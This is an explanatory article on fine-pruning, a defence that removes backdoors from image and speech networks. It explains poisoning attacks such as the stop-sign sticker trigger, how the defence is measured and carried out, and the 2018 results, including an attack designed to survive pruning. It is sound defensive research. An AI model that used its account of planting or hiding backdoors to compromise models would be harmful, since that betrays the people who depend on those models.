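# Fine-pruning: removing neural-network backdoors by zeroing channels of the last convolutional layer, and what it costs in accuracy

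## Backdoors, channels and the two measures of a defence

Fine-pruning is a method for removing a backdoor from a neural network. A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that an attacker plants in a network during training. It appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs the network works normally. The defender switches off the parts of the network that barely activate on ordinary inputs, then briefly trains the rest on clean data, meaning data without the trigger.

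Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, proposed the method and tested it on networks that recognise faces, spoken digits and traffic signs. Although it is old for the field, researchers still compare new defences with it. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found fine-pruning among the three most popular baselines.

### A sign recogniser with a backdoor

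In *BadNets*, Gu, Liu and colleagues trained a network to find traffic signs in photographs taken from a car and to sort them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They added copies of the training images in which they had pasted a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, onto each stop sign and changed its label to "speed limit". The trained network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained only on unaltered images. With a picture of a bomb instead of the square, the attack worked more often (94.2%), but accuracy on ordinary signs fell further, to 87.1%. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

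Adding altered examples to the training data is called poisoning, and the poisoning rate is the share of training examples that carry the trigger. This rate can be small. In a simpler experiment on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found that 10% was enough, and that higher rates made the backdoor more reliable but slightly raised the error on ordinary digits. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, used five rates from 0.1% to 10%. The most common rates in the survey by Abad and colleagues were 1% and 5%.

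The stop-sign attack is targeted, meaning the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance. In an untargeted attack, any wrong answer counts as a success for the attacker. Gu and colleagues also built an untargeted attack by giving each sign with a yellow square a random incorrect label, and the resulting network classified only 1.3% of such signs correctly. An untargeted backdoor is harder to defend against because any mistakes the defence itself introduces on triggered inputs also count as successes.

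In the situation these papers study, the customer has fixed the number and size of the layers, and would notice if the attacker attached a second network to detect the trigger and override the first. The attacker therefore has to encode the backdoor in the weights of the ordinary network, so it makes sense to ask where in the network it is.

### Filters, channels and the last convolutional layer

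The sign recogniser is a convolutional network, which processes an image by passing small filters over it. *Image Classification with CNNs*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), uses a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels with three numbers per pixel. In this example, a filter is a block of 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 weights. The layer places the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number underneath, and adds up the products plus a constant called the bias. The sum is large when the patch resembles the pattern in the filter. The filter fits in 28 × 28 positions, so sliding it across the image gives a 28 × 28 grid of numbers called an activation map.

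Six filters produce six maps, called channels, stacked one behind another. A filter in the next layer covers all six channels at once, so it can respond to combinations of patterns that the earlier filters detected.

After each convolution the network usually applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Writing a for a layer's outputs, w for its weights and b for its biases, layer i computes

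a_i = ReLU(w_i a_{i−1} + b_i).

Liu and colleagues call a unit active when its output is above zero and dormant when its output is zero. For a whole channel, what counts is the average over all positions and over many clean images. ReLU outputs are never negative, so positive and negative values cannot cancel in that average. If it is exactly zero, the channel was zero everywhere on every image. In practice a dormant channel is one whose average on clean inputs is zero or close to it. (The 2018 paper uses the word "neuron" here, but a footnote makes clear that pruning a neuron means removing one output channel.)

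Filters in the first layer tend to pick up edges and colour contrasts, while filters in deeper layers pick up larger structures such as eyes or letters. The fully connected layers, where every output depends on every input, follow the last convolutional layer and turn the features into one score per class. In a plain network of this kind, they receive information about the image only through the channels of the last convolutional layer. The sign recogniser has 256 of these channels. If the defender sets one to zero, the corresponding feature is lost for every class. Liu and colleagues pruned only this layer because they reasoned that later layers encode the features from earlier ones sparsely, with few active units, so removing a unit there changes the network's behaviour more.

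### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Two numbers describe a network that has, or may have, a backdoor. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, trigger-free test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the network does what the attacker wants. For a targeted attack that means counting the triggered images that land in the attacker's chosen class. For an untargeted attack Liu and colleagues use a different formula:

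attack success rate = 1 − (accuracy on triggered inputs ÷ accuracy on clean inputs).

The sign recogniser with the untargeted backdoor had 86.4% accuracy on clean signs and 1.3% on triggered ones, which gives an attack success rate of about 98.5%. The same formula gives about 9% for the honestly trained network, which has no backdoor, because its accuracy was 90.0% on clean signs and 82.0% on signs with the yellow square. Presumably the square covers part of the sign and makes it harder to read.

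The success rate of a targeted attack also stays above zero when there is no backdoor, because any classifier sometimes puts an image in the target class by mistake. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with at most ten poisoned images among 50,000. They kept as controls only networks with an attack success rate below 5%, and their rates ranged from 0.6% to 4.5%. A defence that lowers a backdoored network's rate to 2% may therefore have removed the backdoor completely.

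A defence has to be judged on both clean accuracy and attack success rate. High clean accuracy doesn't show that a backdoor is gone, because a competent attacker delivers a network that already has it. A low attack success rate is just as easy to get, by ruining the network. If a defence leaves a ten-class network answering at random, the network is useless but the backdoor is effectively gone. The success rate of a targeted backdoor that used to work every time falls from 100% to 10%, because the network puts a triggered image in the target class one time in ten. On the untargeted formula the attack success rate is zero, because the network is equally inaccurate with and without the trigger.

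Some backdoor defences also wreck the network. Xu and colleagues ran anti-backdoor learning (ABL) on CIFAR-10 networks. In one set of runs, it removed a simple patch backdoor from all eleven poisoned networks. But across several attack recipes, it wrecked 41 of 50 control networks that had no working backdoor. Abad and colleagues tested a range of defences, not including fine-pruning, on ImageNet-1K, a dataset of over a million images in a thousand classes. All but one either left the backdoor working or drove clean accuracy to nearly zero. In their survey, about 65% of defences at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences were reported with an attack success rate, but only about 48% and 39%, respectively, with a clean accuracy.

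Clean accuracy and attack success rate are better read side by side than combined into one number. Liu and colleagues define the defender's utility as clean accuracy minus attack success rate. Wu and colleagues use a "defense effectiveness rate", which is half of (drop in attack success rate − drop in clean accuracy + 1), with negative drops counted as zero. Both can mislead at the extremes, where destroying a network can look like a slight improvement. For example, replacing a ten-class network that has 94% clean accuracy and a targeted backdoor that always works with random guessing raises the utility from −0.06 to 0. It also gives an effectiveness rate of 0.53, compared with 0.50 for leaving the network unchanged.

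A low attack success rate does not mean that the network classifies triggered inputs correctly. A network that no longer classifies the stickered stop sign as a speed limit might now classify it as a warning sign. Wu and colleagues therefore also record robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that the network assigns to their true class. Robust accuracy and the attack success rate add up to at most one, and the remainder is the share of triggered inputs assigned to a wrong class other than the attacker's target.

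### What the defender has to work with

The 2018 paper assumes a user who cannot afford to train a large network and pays someone else to do it. The user sends the trainer the training data and a description of the architecture, and gets back the trained weights. The user also keeps a clean validation set that the trainer never sees, and accepts the network only if its accuracy on that set is high enough, for instance above a threshold in the contract.

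The attacker, who trains the network, can do almost anything else: add any number of poisoned examples, alter clean ones, change how training runs, or set weights by hand. Liu and colleagues chose a strong attacker on purpose, because a defence is more convincing if it stops one. Research on attacks usefully assumes a weaker attacker, since success is then more convincing.

The validation set does not expose the backdoor, because none of its images contains the trigger. In the digit experiments in *BadNets* (2017), the preprint of the traffic-sign study, the backdoored networks' error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of the honestly trained network. The defender does not know what the trigger is or whether there is one, and so can compute only the first of the two measures, clean accuracy. Researchers can report the second, attack success rate, because they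 planted the backdoor themselves. A real defender has to decide when to stop pruning without knowing the attack success rate, and may be pruning a network that never had a backdoor.

The defender has full access to the weights and some clean data. The amount of clean data, called the clean-data budget, varies between studies. Wu and colleagues give fine-pruning and similar methods 5% of the training set, which is 2,500 images on CIFAR-10. Abad and colleagues describe a clean holdout set as a standard assumption, but they object to defences that need clean examples from the original training data. Someone who downloads a network from a public repository often has no such data. The assumption is easier to accept in the 2018 setting, where the user supplied the training data.

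### Units that respond only to the trigger

The idea for the defence came from examining the backdoored sign recogniser. Gu and colleagues averaged the activations of the untargeted version's last convolutional layer, once over clean images and once over images with the yellow square, and subtracted one set of averages from the other. Three groups of units were active only when the trigger was present, and the trigger made no difference to the rest of the layer.

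The digit networks had shown something similar in their first layer, where some filters were plainly dedicated to the trigger. The sign recogniser had no such filters in its early layers. Gu and colleagues think this is partly because signs and their stickers appear at many sizes and angles. In the preprint, they add that the network may build its trigger detector over several layers, as it does for other complex shapes. If so, the last convolutional layer is a sensible place to look for the detector.

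A further experiment comes close to showing that these units cause the misreading, which an average alone cannot do. Gu and colleagues imagined a second user who downloads the American network and adapts it to Swedish signs, keeping the convolutional layers and retraining the fully connected ones from scratch on clean Swedish images. The same units still fired on the trigger, and the adapted network scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on triggered ones. When the researchers multiplied the input weights and biases of the trigger units by 20 before handing the network over, accuracy on triggered signs dropped to 45.1%. At a factor of 100, it was 30.8%. Because amplifying these units made the backdoor stronger, switching them off might well disable it.

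Clean accuracy also fell in the same experiment, to 68.3% at a factor of 20 and 59.4% at a factor of 100. Multiplying the weights and bias of a ReLU unit by a positive number multiplies its output by that number, so a unit that outputs zero still outputs zero. If all the trigger units had output zero on clean Swedish signs, clean accuracy would not have changed. Some of them must therefore have been weakly active on clean signs, at least on the new task.

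Liu and colleagues repeated the measurement on their face and speech networks and again found units that responded to inputs containing the trigger but not to clean inputs. They took this as a sign that backdoors use spare capacity. A network that can learn a hidden behaviour without getting worse at its main task must have had room for it, and that room appears to be in the dormant units. This helps a defender who doesn't have the trigger, because finding the dormant channels requires only clean images.

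## The procedure step by step

Fine-pruning has a pruning stage, which goes on until clean accuracy falls past a set limit, and then a fine-tuning stage.

### Ranking and zeroing the channels

The defender runs the clean inputs through the network and records the activation maps of the last convolutional layer. With N inputs and P positions in each map, the score of channel k is its average output:

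s_k = (1 / NP) × Σ a_k(n, p).

Here a_k(n, p) is the output of channel k at position p for input n, and the sum runs over all inputs and positions. In a CIFAR-10 network whose last feature maps are 4 × 4, 2,500 images give 40,000 values per channel.

A channel that is weakly active on every image can have the same average activation as one that is strongly active on only a few. A channel that outputs 10 on one image in 500 and zero on the rest has a score of 0.02. Even if that channel recognises an unusual road sign, the ranking will still place it among the first to be pruned. This kind of error is more likely when the clean set is small. TrojanZoo, a software toolkit for studying backdoors, uses 50 clean images by default, according to its *attack_agnostic* documentation page, which is five per class in a ten-class task.

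Once every channel has a score, the rest is a loop:

```
start = clean accuracy of the network
for each channel k:
    score[k] = mean output of k over all clean inputs and positions
    mask[k] = 1

for each channel k, from lowest score to highest:
    mask[k] = 0
    if start - (clean accuracy with this mask) > tolerance:
        mask[k] = 1
        stop

fine-tune the network on clean data, keeping the mask fixed
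```

The line that sets mask[k] back to 1 restores the last channel pruned, whose removal lowered accuracy too far. Liu and colleagues stop pruning when accuracy drops below the threshold, but they don't specify whether to restore that channel. Restoring it keeps the pruned network within the tolerance.

Before 2018, people were already pruning networks to reduce the computation they needed, and had found that they could remove many channels with little loss of accuracy. Liu and colleagues applied the technique to security. They pruned only the last convolutional layer because they thought pruning there changes the network's behaviour most. That was the third convolutional layer in their face network and the fifth in their speech and traffic-sign networks. Some later versions prune more layers. Xu and colleagues, for example, mostly pruned every convolutional layer with at least 64 output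 channels, so two results labelled "fine-pruning" may come from pruning different layers.

### An invented example with six channels

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the last convolutional layer has six channels, A to F, whose average activations on clean inputs are 0.00, 0.02, 0.05, 0.40, 0.90 and 1.30. Channel C hardly reacts to clean inputs but activates strongly when the trigger is present. Clean accuracy starts at 95.0% and the tolerance is 4 points, so the loop stops when clean accuracy falls below 91.0%.

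| Channels zeroed | Clean accuracy | Attack success, trigger in C | Attack success, trigger in F |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 99% | 99% |
| A | 95.0% | 99% | 99% |
| A, B | 95.0% | 99% | 99% |
| A, B, C | 95.0% | 3% | 99% |
| A, B, C, D | 94.8% | 3% | 99% |
| A, B, C, D, E | 90.1% | 3% | 99% |

Zeroing A and B has no effect on either measure, because neither clean nor triggered images depend on them. Zeroing C disables the backdoor without lowering clean accuracy. The 3% of triggered images still classified as the attacker's class are ordinary mistakes. Zeroing D lowers clean accuracy by 0.2 points and zeroing E lowers it by another 4.7, which brings the total loss to 4.9 points and ends the loop. The defender restores E, then fine-tunes the network with A, B, C and D still zeroed.

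Liu and colleagues saw roughly this sequence in their own networks. Pruning first removed channels that no input activated, then channels that only the backdoor used, and finally channels that the network needed for clean inputs.

If the trigger is instead in F, a busy channel that the network also uses for ordinary images, the clean averages, the accuracy column and the stopping point all stay the same. F is still on when the loop stops, so the backdoor works as well as before. A higher tolerance would not help, because F is the only channel left to cut after E, and with all six channels off the network would give every image the same answer.

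If the trigger were in E, the fifth cut would disable the backdoor. The outcome would then depend on whether the defender restored E, which the 2018 description leaves open. Restoring E would bring the backdoor back, while leaving E off would keep it disabled but lose 4.9 points of accuracy.

The defender sees only the accuracy column. It is the same whether the trigger is in C, E or F, and a network that never had a backdoor could produce the same five cuts and accuracies.

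### When to stop

The defender doesn't have the attack success rate and so can't tell which cut removes the backdoor. The rule is therefore to keep cutting as long as the accuracy loss stays within the tolerance. In the example, the backdoor is gone after three cuts, but the loop makes a fourth because the loss is still small enough. Liu and colleagues used a tolerance of 4% for all three of their networks, where the backdoor failed only after 68% to 82% of the layer's channels were removed.

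The rule does not test whether a network has a backdoor, so it removes channels from a clean network until accuracy has suffered, just as it does from a poisoned one. If a contract specifies a minimum accuracy, the defender can use that as the limit. Otherwise, the defender has to set the tolerance by judging how much accuracy to give up to guard against a possible backdoor.

A simpler rule is to zero a fixed fraction of the channels, starting with the lowest scores. The defender then doesn't need to measure accuracy during pruning, but has to guess the fraction. TrojanZoo follows this rule, but its documentation gives two different defaults, 0.95 in the code signature and 0.02 in the explanation below it. In a layer of 256 channels, the first would zero 243 channels and the second only 5, too few to disable any of the three 2018 backdoors.

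Xu and colleagues tried pruning several fractions of the channels across many layers in 14 CIFAR-10 networks, each with a small patch as its trigger. They then fine-tuned for ten epochs (passes through the clean data) and counted the backdoor as removed if the attack success rate was at most 5%. Pruning 20% removed the backdoor in 10 of the networks, and pruning 30% or 40% removed it in all 14. The networks were all trained the same way with different random seeds, so a defender with one of the four where 20% failed would have had no sign that it was too little.

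The BackdoorBench benchmark's version of fine-pruning does use the attack success rate to choose a model. According to its documentation, *defense.fp*, the program ranks the channels by mean activation, prunes and tests in steps, and saves the model with the greatest difference between clean accuracy and attack success rate. Liu and colleagues call this difference the defender's utility.

In the six-channel example with the trigger in C, the difference is −4.0 for the first three rows, then 92.0, 91.8 and 87.1. The rule therefore picks the network with A, B and C zeroed, which is the first one without the backdoor. Zeroing D as well would lose another 0.2 points. With the trigger in F, the difference never rises above −4.0, so pruning doesn't help.

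A real defender has no triggered inputs and so could not apply this stopping rule. Anyone who had them could address the backdoor more directly, for example by training the network on them with the correct labels. In research, the rule is useful for finding the best network that this order of pruning could produce, but it is a poor basis for comparing fine-pruning with a method whose stopping point was chosen without triggered inputs.

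The same documentation also lists a tolerance for clean accuracy among the settings but doesn't explain how it combines with the difference rule. The tolerance might only end the loop, with the final network then selected by the difference rule from those tested so far, or it might determine the final network itself. The description alone isn't enough to tell how far the benchmark's fine-pruning results depend on knowing the trigger.

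Another defence in the same benchmark shows how much this sort of knowledge can matter. Adversarial neuron pruning chooses channels by a different test, but it also needs a threshold for how many to remove. Xu and colleagues found that the benchmark's code tries a range of thresholds and keeps the one with the lowest attack success on triggered test images, provided clean accuracy stays within 10% of its starting value. They replaced this with a rule that never uses attack success and ran both on control networks with no working backdoor. The average loss of clean accuracy rose from 2.5 to 6.4 points. The original rule hardly pruned these networks because the triggered images showed there was almost nothing to remove. A defender without the trigger could not have used that rule and would have had the larger loss of accuracy.

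### Making sure a channel is silent

Zeroing a channel means that its output is 0 at every position for every input. The most direct way to do this in code is to multiply the output by a mask that is 1 for channels to keep and 0 for the others:

new a_k = mask_k × a_k.

The deep-learning library MindSpore has a pruning tool for compression that works this way. It runs the convolution, applies batch normalisation, and multiplies the result by a mask of ones and zeros. The program still computes the unwanted channel before zeroing it, so a mask alone saves no computing time, but that doesn't matter for a backdoor defence.

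A programmer might instead set all the weights in the channel's filter to zero. The channel's output then no longer depends on the image, but it may still be nonzero. If the filter has a bias b, the output is ReLU(b) at every position, which is positive whenever b is positive.

Batch normalisation causes the same problem in a less obvious way. Many networks apply it after each convolution to keep the channels' outputs in a steady range. For each channel, it subtracts the mean μ, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies by a learned number γ and adds a learned number β:

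y = γ × (z − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β.

Here z is the output of the convolution, μ and σ² are its mean and variance, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. During training, the network computes μ and σ² from the current batch of inputs. Afterwards, it uses averages of these values that it stored during training.

If the filter's weights are zero and it has no bias, z is zero everywhere and the formula gives β − γμ/√(σ² + ε). If training continues, the stored mean also drifts to zero and only β remains. In both cases the result is a constant, which the ReLU leaves unchanged if it is positive.

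Xu and colleagues zeroed the weights of the pruned filters in their own code, but the output of those channels still averaged 0.331 after batch normalisation. All 153 masked channels output zero only after they also set γ and β to zero.

A constant is the same for triggered and clean images, so the channel can no longer detect the trigger. But the constant still adds a fixed amount to the next layer's input. If that layer had learned to treat the channel as evidence for the attacker's class, the constant pushes every image slightly toward that class. In the reference code for adversarial neuron pruning, the mask by design multiplies only γ, so a pruned channel still outputs its β.

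Residual networks need a further precaution. They consist of blocks in which a shortcut adds the block's input x to the output F(x) of its convolutions:

y = F(x) + x.

In a residual network, the defender prunes the output of the last block, x + F(x), rather than the last convolution. If the defender zeroes only channel k of F(x), the block still outputs channel k of x. The first version of the code by Xu and colleagues masked the last convolution of a ResNet-18, a common residual network, which changed almost nothing because the shortcut bypassed it. They now rank and mask the channels of the sum, which is what the classifier receives. At 95% pruning, 26 of the 512 channels remain active.

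Anyone who reimplemented fine-pruning had to decide such details with little guidance. Liu and colleagues released code, but according to TrojanZoo's documentation, it relies on Caffe, an older framework, and the code for the pruning step is not public.

### Fine-tuning with the mask in place

Fine-tuning continues training from the network's existing weights. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is lower than in the original training because the weights should already be close to good values. The remaining channels can adjust to the removal of the others, which restores some or all of the lost accuracy.

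The pruned channels have to stay off during fine-tuning. If the program multiplies their outputs by a mask, they stay off however their weights change. If it sets their weights to zero instead, it has to do so again after every update. Xu and colleagues at first did this only once, before fine-tuning. Gradient descent, which updates the weights, then made them nonzero again, leaving an ordinary fine-tuned network with no channels pruned. Correcting this fault, along with those in the batch normalisation and the residual shortcut, lowered the average accuracy loss from 2.81 to 2.51 points over a set of fine-tuning and fine-pruning runs.

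The choice of clean images also affects how often the backdoor is removed. In the same project, a programming error gave the defender exactly the images that the attacker had poisoned, now with correct labels. Fine-tuning and fine-pruning together removed the backdoor in 47 of 48 runs. When Xu and colleagues drew the clean images independently, as a real defender would have to, the number fell to 37 of 48. A defender should also keep some clean images out of fine-tuning and use them to measure accuracy, because accuracy on images the network has just trained on is likely to be misleadingly high.

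This stage has no standard length. Liu and colleagues trained until the network stopped improving. TrojanZoo's default is ten epochs, and BackdoorBench uses 100. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, training for 100 epochs instead of ten helped only a little, raising successful removals from 37 to 42 of 48 and reducing the average accuracy loss from 2.51 to 2.20 points.

### Why fine-tuning alone can miss a dormant channel

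The defender prunes the network before retraining it because retraining alone can leave the backdoor in place. If a backdoor channel is off for all the clean training inputs, gradient descent doesn't update its weights, and a trigger can still activate it afterward.

Take one position of one clean image. Before the ReLU, the channel has the value z = w·u + b, where w is the filter, b its bias, and u the patch of the previous layer that the filter covers. After the ReLU it has the value a = max(0, z). Training tries to reduce the loss L, a measure of how wrong the network's answers are, by moving each weight against its gradient. By the chain rule, the gradient for the filter is

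∂L/∂w = Σ (∂L/∂a) × [z > 0] × u,

where the sum runs over all images and positions. The bracket [z > 0] is the slope of the ReLU, which is 1 when the channel is on and 0 when it is off.

If the channel is off at every position of every clean image, each term in the sum is zero, so the filter gets no update. Its bias gets none for the same reason. In the next layer, some weight v connects the channel to the attacker's class. The gradient for v is proportional to a, which is also zero on all clean data. Fine-tuning therefore changes neither the trigger detector nor its connection to the attacker's class. On a triggered image, z is positive again and the backdoor works.

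Liu and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on clean data tends to leave dormant channels unchanged, because clean accuracy doesn't depend on them. Pruning removes these channels first, since they have the lowest average activation on clean images. Fine-tuning can also change channels that clean images activate, which pruning would leave in place.

The argument is exact only for a channel that outputs zero on every clean input. Channel C in the example has an average of 0.05, so it is active on some clean inputs and receives a gradient from them. Liu and colleagues accordingly write in their discussion that the gradients are close to zero. These updates are computed to improve the answers on clean images, and any weakening of the response to the trigger is a side effect.

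Weight decay is another exception. Many training programs shrink every weight slightly at each update, whether it has a gradient or not. With learning rate η and decay rate λ, a weight without a gradient follows

new w = (1 − ηλ) × w.

Xu and colleagues used a learning rate of η = 0.01 and a weight decay of λ = 0.0005 in one of their fine-tuning settings. On 2,500 images, with a batch size of 128, ten epochs amount to about 200 updates. Over those updates, weight decay shrinks a weight by about 0.1% in total, or by up to 1% with momentum, which accumulates successive updates. This is far too little to disable a strong trigger detector. Zhu (2023) observed in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* that backdoor-related neurons often have larger weights than others, which may make such a small reduction even less adequate. The paper's modified fine-tuning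 method aims to shrink those weights.

A more serious complication is that fine-tuning does change the earlier layers, because clean images use them. These layers supply the input to a dormant channel in the last convolutional layer. The filter w may stay the same while u, its input on a triggered image, changes so much that w·u + b is no longer positive. The stored averages in batch normalisation can also shift, and other channels may learn to produce stronger evidence for the correct class. Any of these changes can make the backdoor fail without changing the channel that detects the trigger.

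When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their face network without pruning it, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 0% and clean accuracy stayed at 97.8%. In their traffic-sign network, fine-tuning alone lowered the attack success rate only from 99.1% to 92.1%.

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their 14 networks at three learning rates, again without pruning. Fine-tuning at 0.01 removed none of the backdoors and left the average attack success rate at 85.6%. At 0.02 it removed one backdoor, and at 0.05 it removed all 14 and left the average attack success rate at 1.8%. Weights with a gradient of exactly zero don't change at any learning rate, so the backdoors in these networks must have depended on weights that clean data could change. In a set of eight such networks, fine-tuning at 0.05 lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points, while fine-pruning with 30% of the channels removed lowered it by 2.1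 points.

The zero-gradient argument therefore explains how a backdoor can survive fine-tuning, but it doesn't mean that a given backdoor will. Pruning first doesn't guarantee success either. Liu and colleagues describe fine-tuning as ordinary training continued from a starting point that the attacker chose. They could not rule out that an attacker might defeat the method by finding a starting point close to a solution that does well on clean data and still contains the backdoor. They suggested adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise is certain to erase the backdoor, because in the extreme it amounts to training from scratch, but they left open how much is enough.

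### Computing cost

Scoring the channels requires no training and only one forward pass per clean input, in which the network computes its answer. For this reason, Liu and colleagues say the pruning defence takes little computation.

The pruning loop can take longer than the scoring because it measures accuracy again after each cut. With 256 channels and 2,500 images, a simple program could need up to 640,000 forward passes. Ten epochs of fine-tuning on the same images take only 25,000 forward passes and as many backward passes to compute the gradients. Pruning changes nothing before the last convolutional layer, so in a plain network the defender can store that layer's output for each image and recompute only the few layers after it. Zeroing several channels between measurements also saves time, and BackdoorBench has a setting for the share of channels to remove at each step.

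Fine-tuning takes little compute compared with the original training because the clean set is small. BackdoorBench trains most of its CIFAR-10 networks for 100 epochs on 50,000 images, or 5 million image passes. Ten epochs of fine-tuning on 2,500 clean images take 0.5% as many passes, and the benchmark's own 100 epochs of fine-tuning take 5%.

The 2018 paper gives running times only for hardware of that period. Liu and colleagues report that fine-tuning AlexNet, the image-recognition design they used for speech, finished within an hour, and elsewhere that their networks converged in a few minutes on high-end graphics cards. They contrast this with more than six days to train AlexNet from scratch. That comparison probably overstates the time saved, because the six-day figure comes from another publication, and their own speech network had only 3,000 clean training samples and would presumably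 have trained much faster. Their broader point, that fine-pruning makes sense only if it takes much less computation than retraining, doesn't depend on the exact ratio.

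## The 2018 experiments on face, speech and traffic-sign networks

Liu and colleagues rebuilt three previously published backdoors and tested pruning alone, fine-tuning alone and the two combined against each. They also designed an attack to get past pruning and tested the same defences against it.

### The three networks

The first network recognises faces, and its trigger is a pair of sunglasses. It identifies anyone wearing them as a person chosen by the attacker. Chen, Liu and colleagues introduced this attack in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017). With one purple pair, 57 poisoned images in a dataset of about 600,000 were enough for an attack success rate above 90%.

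For their own version, Liu and colleagues used the same dataset, YouTube Aligned Face, which contains faces from online video frames. They took 100 images of each of 1,283 people and used 90 for training and 10 for testing, giving 115,470 training images and 12,830 test images. Their network, DeepID, has three convolutional layers, followed by two parallel branches that feed the last two fully connected layers. To plant the backdoor, they picked 180 people at random, pasted the sunglasses onto their faces and labelled the images as the target person. The trained network had 97.8% clean accuracy and a 100% attack success rate.

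The second network recognises spoken digits, and its trigger is a fixed pattern of noise added to the recording. The attacker wants the network to label a digit with this noise as the next digit up, with nine becoming zero. The network is AlexNet, which was designed for images, so the recordings presumably enter it as spectrograms, which are pictures of how a sound's frequencies change over time. The dataset is much smaller than the face dataset, with 3,000 training recordings (300 per digit) and 1,684 test recordings. The attack added 300 poisoned recordings, about 9% of the enlarged training set. Clean accuracy was 99%, but the attack success rate was only 77%, even before any attempt to remove the backdoor.

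The third network is the traffic-sign recogniser from *BadNets*, with a Post-it note as the trigger. It uses Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions of the photograph that might contain a sign and then classifies each region. Liu and colleagues rebuilt only the untargeted version of the attack. They had 6,889 training images and 1,724 test images. For every training image they added a copy with the Post-it note and a random wrong label, so half of the images the network trained on were poisoned. The network reached 85% clean accuracy and an attack success rate of 99.2%, calculated with the formula for untargeted attacks.

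### Pruning alone

For each network, Liu and colleagues plotted clean accuracy and attack success against the fraction of channels pruned from the last convolutional layer.

The curves for clean accuracy and attack success have three phases, which match the order in which pruning removes unused, backdoor and useful channels. At first both curves are flat. Then attack success drops steeply while clean accuracy barely changes. In the last phase, clean accuracy starts to fall too.

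The backdoor's success rate fell steeply only once 68% to 82% of the channels were gone, depending on the network. The speech and sign networks have 256 channels in this layer, so that would be about 174 to 210 channels. Clean accuracy was still close to its starting value at that point, so less than a third of the layer was enough for the ordinary task. This fits the idea that backdoors occupy spare capacity, since all three networks had a great deal of it.

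With a tolerance of 4%, pruning stopped after the steep drop in all three cases. Attack success fell from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for signs. (Two of these starting figures are a point or so lower than the ones given for the same networks elsewhere in the paper, without an explanation.)

Liu and colleagues describe the pruned networks as "immune to backdoor attacks", which is fair for the face network but overstates the results for the other two. A speech network that gets about 95% of ordinary digits right should seldom confuse a digit with the next one up, so an attack success rate of 13% looks like more than ordinary error. Either part of the backdoor survived or the noise itself makes digits hard to recognise. The pruned traffic-sign network had an attack success rate of 35% and a clean accuracy of about 81%, which means it classified roughly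 53% of stickered signs correctly.

The stopping rule worked because clean accuracy happened to hold up until after the backdoor had failed. Liu and colleagues had measured both clean accuracy and the backdoor's success rate when they reported that a 4% tolerance was enough, but a defender would have to choose a tolerance from clean accuracy alone.

### An attack designed to survive pruning

Pruning the least active channels first makes sense if clean and triggered inputs activate different channels. Liu and colleagues found that an attacker who knew about the defence could make both kinds of input activate the same channels in all three networks. They call this the pruning-aware attack. Abad and colleagues found that researchers almost never test defences against attackers who know about them, so the 2018 work deserves credit for including such a test.

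In the face network with the new backdoor, about 84% of the channels in the last convolutional layer stayed dormant on both clean and triggered inputs, leaving about 16% active. The active share was about 15% in the speech network (roughly 38 of 256 channels) and 3% in the traffic-sign network (roughly 8 of 256).

One channel can serve both purposes because a ReLU output has no upper limit, so the next layer can use the strength of the response. Suppose, for example, that a channel outputs 1 on an ordinary face and 5 on a face with the sunglasses. A unit in the next layer that computes ReLU(a − 3), where a is the channel's output, then gives 0 for the ordinary face and 2 for the other, and so detects the sunglasses. The channel's average on clean inputs is 1, well above that of a dormant channel, so the defender prunes it late. Liu and colleagues also mention that the trigger may work by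 suppressing channels that clean inputs would activate.

Pruning worked poorly against these networks. In the face network, clean accuracy had fallen from above 97% to below 23% by the time attack success began to drop. In the speech network, clean accuracy and attack success declined together. Reducing attack success to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the original backdoor. In the sign network, pruning lowered clean accuracy while attack success remained high. A defender willing to lose at most 4% of clean accuracy would have stopped early in each case, with most or all of the backdoor still in place.

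Before any defence, the pruning-aware networks were slightly less accurate than the original ones on clean faces (97.4% against 97.8%) and speech (98.8% against 99.0%), and the gap was larger for signs (82.0% against 84.9%), although Liu and colleagues write that the clean accuracy is the same. Attack success on signs was also lower, at about 90% instead of 99%. The sign network may not have had enough room to fit both behaviours into 3% of the layer, but it is hard to be sure from one network of each kind.

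### Adding fine-tuning

Sharing channels with ordinary face recognition protects a backdoor from pruning but exposes it to fine-tuning. Clean face images activate the shared channels and produce gradients in them, while dormant channels get none. Fine-tuning on clean images therefore changes the weights that a shared-channel backdoor depends on, even though the training doesn't target the backdoor. On this account the two stages are complementary, since pruning removes the backdoors in dormant channels that fine-tuning would leave intact.

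The full results are below. Each cell gives clean accuracy first and attack success second, in percent.

| Network and attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, original | 97.8 / 100.0 | 97.8 / 0.0 | 97.8 / 0.0 |
| Faces, pruning-aware | 97.4 / 99.8 | 97.8 / 0.0 | 97.7 / 0.0 |
| Speech, original | 99.0 / 77.0 | 99.0 / 43.5 | 98.8 / 2.0 |
| Speech, pruning-aware | 98.8 / 78.0 | 98.8 / 52.0 | 98.6 / 0.0 |
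| Signs, original | 84.9 / 99.1 | 85.7 / 92.1 | 87.3 / 28.8 |
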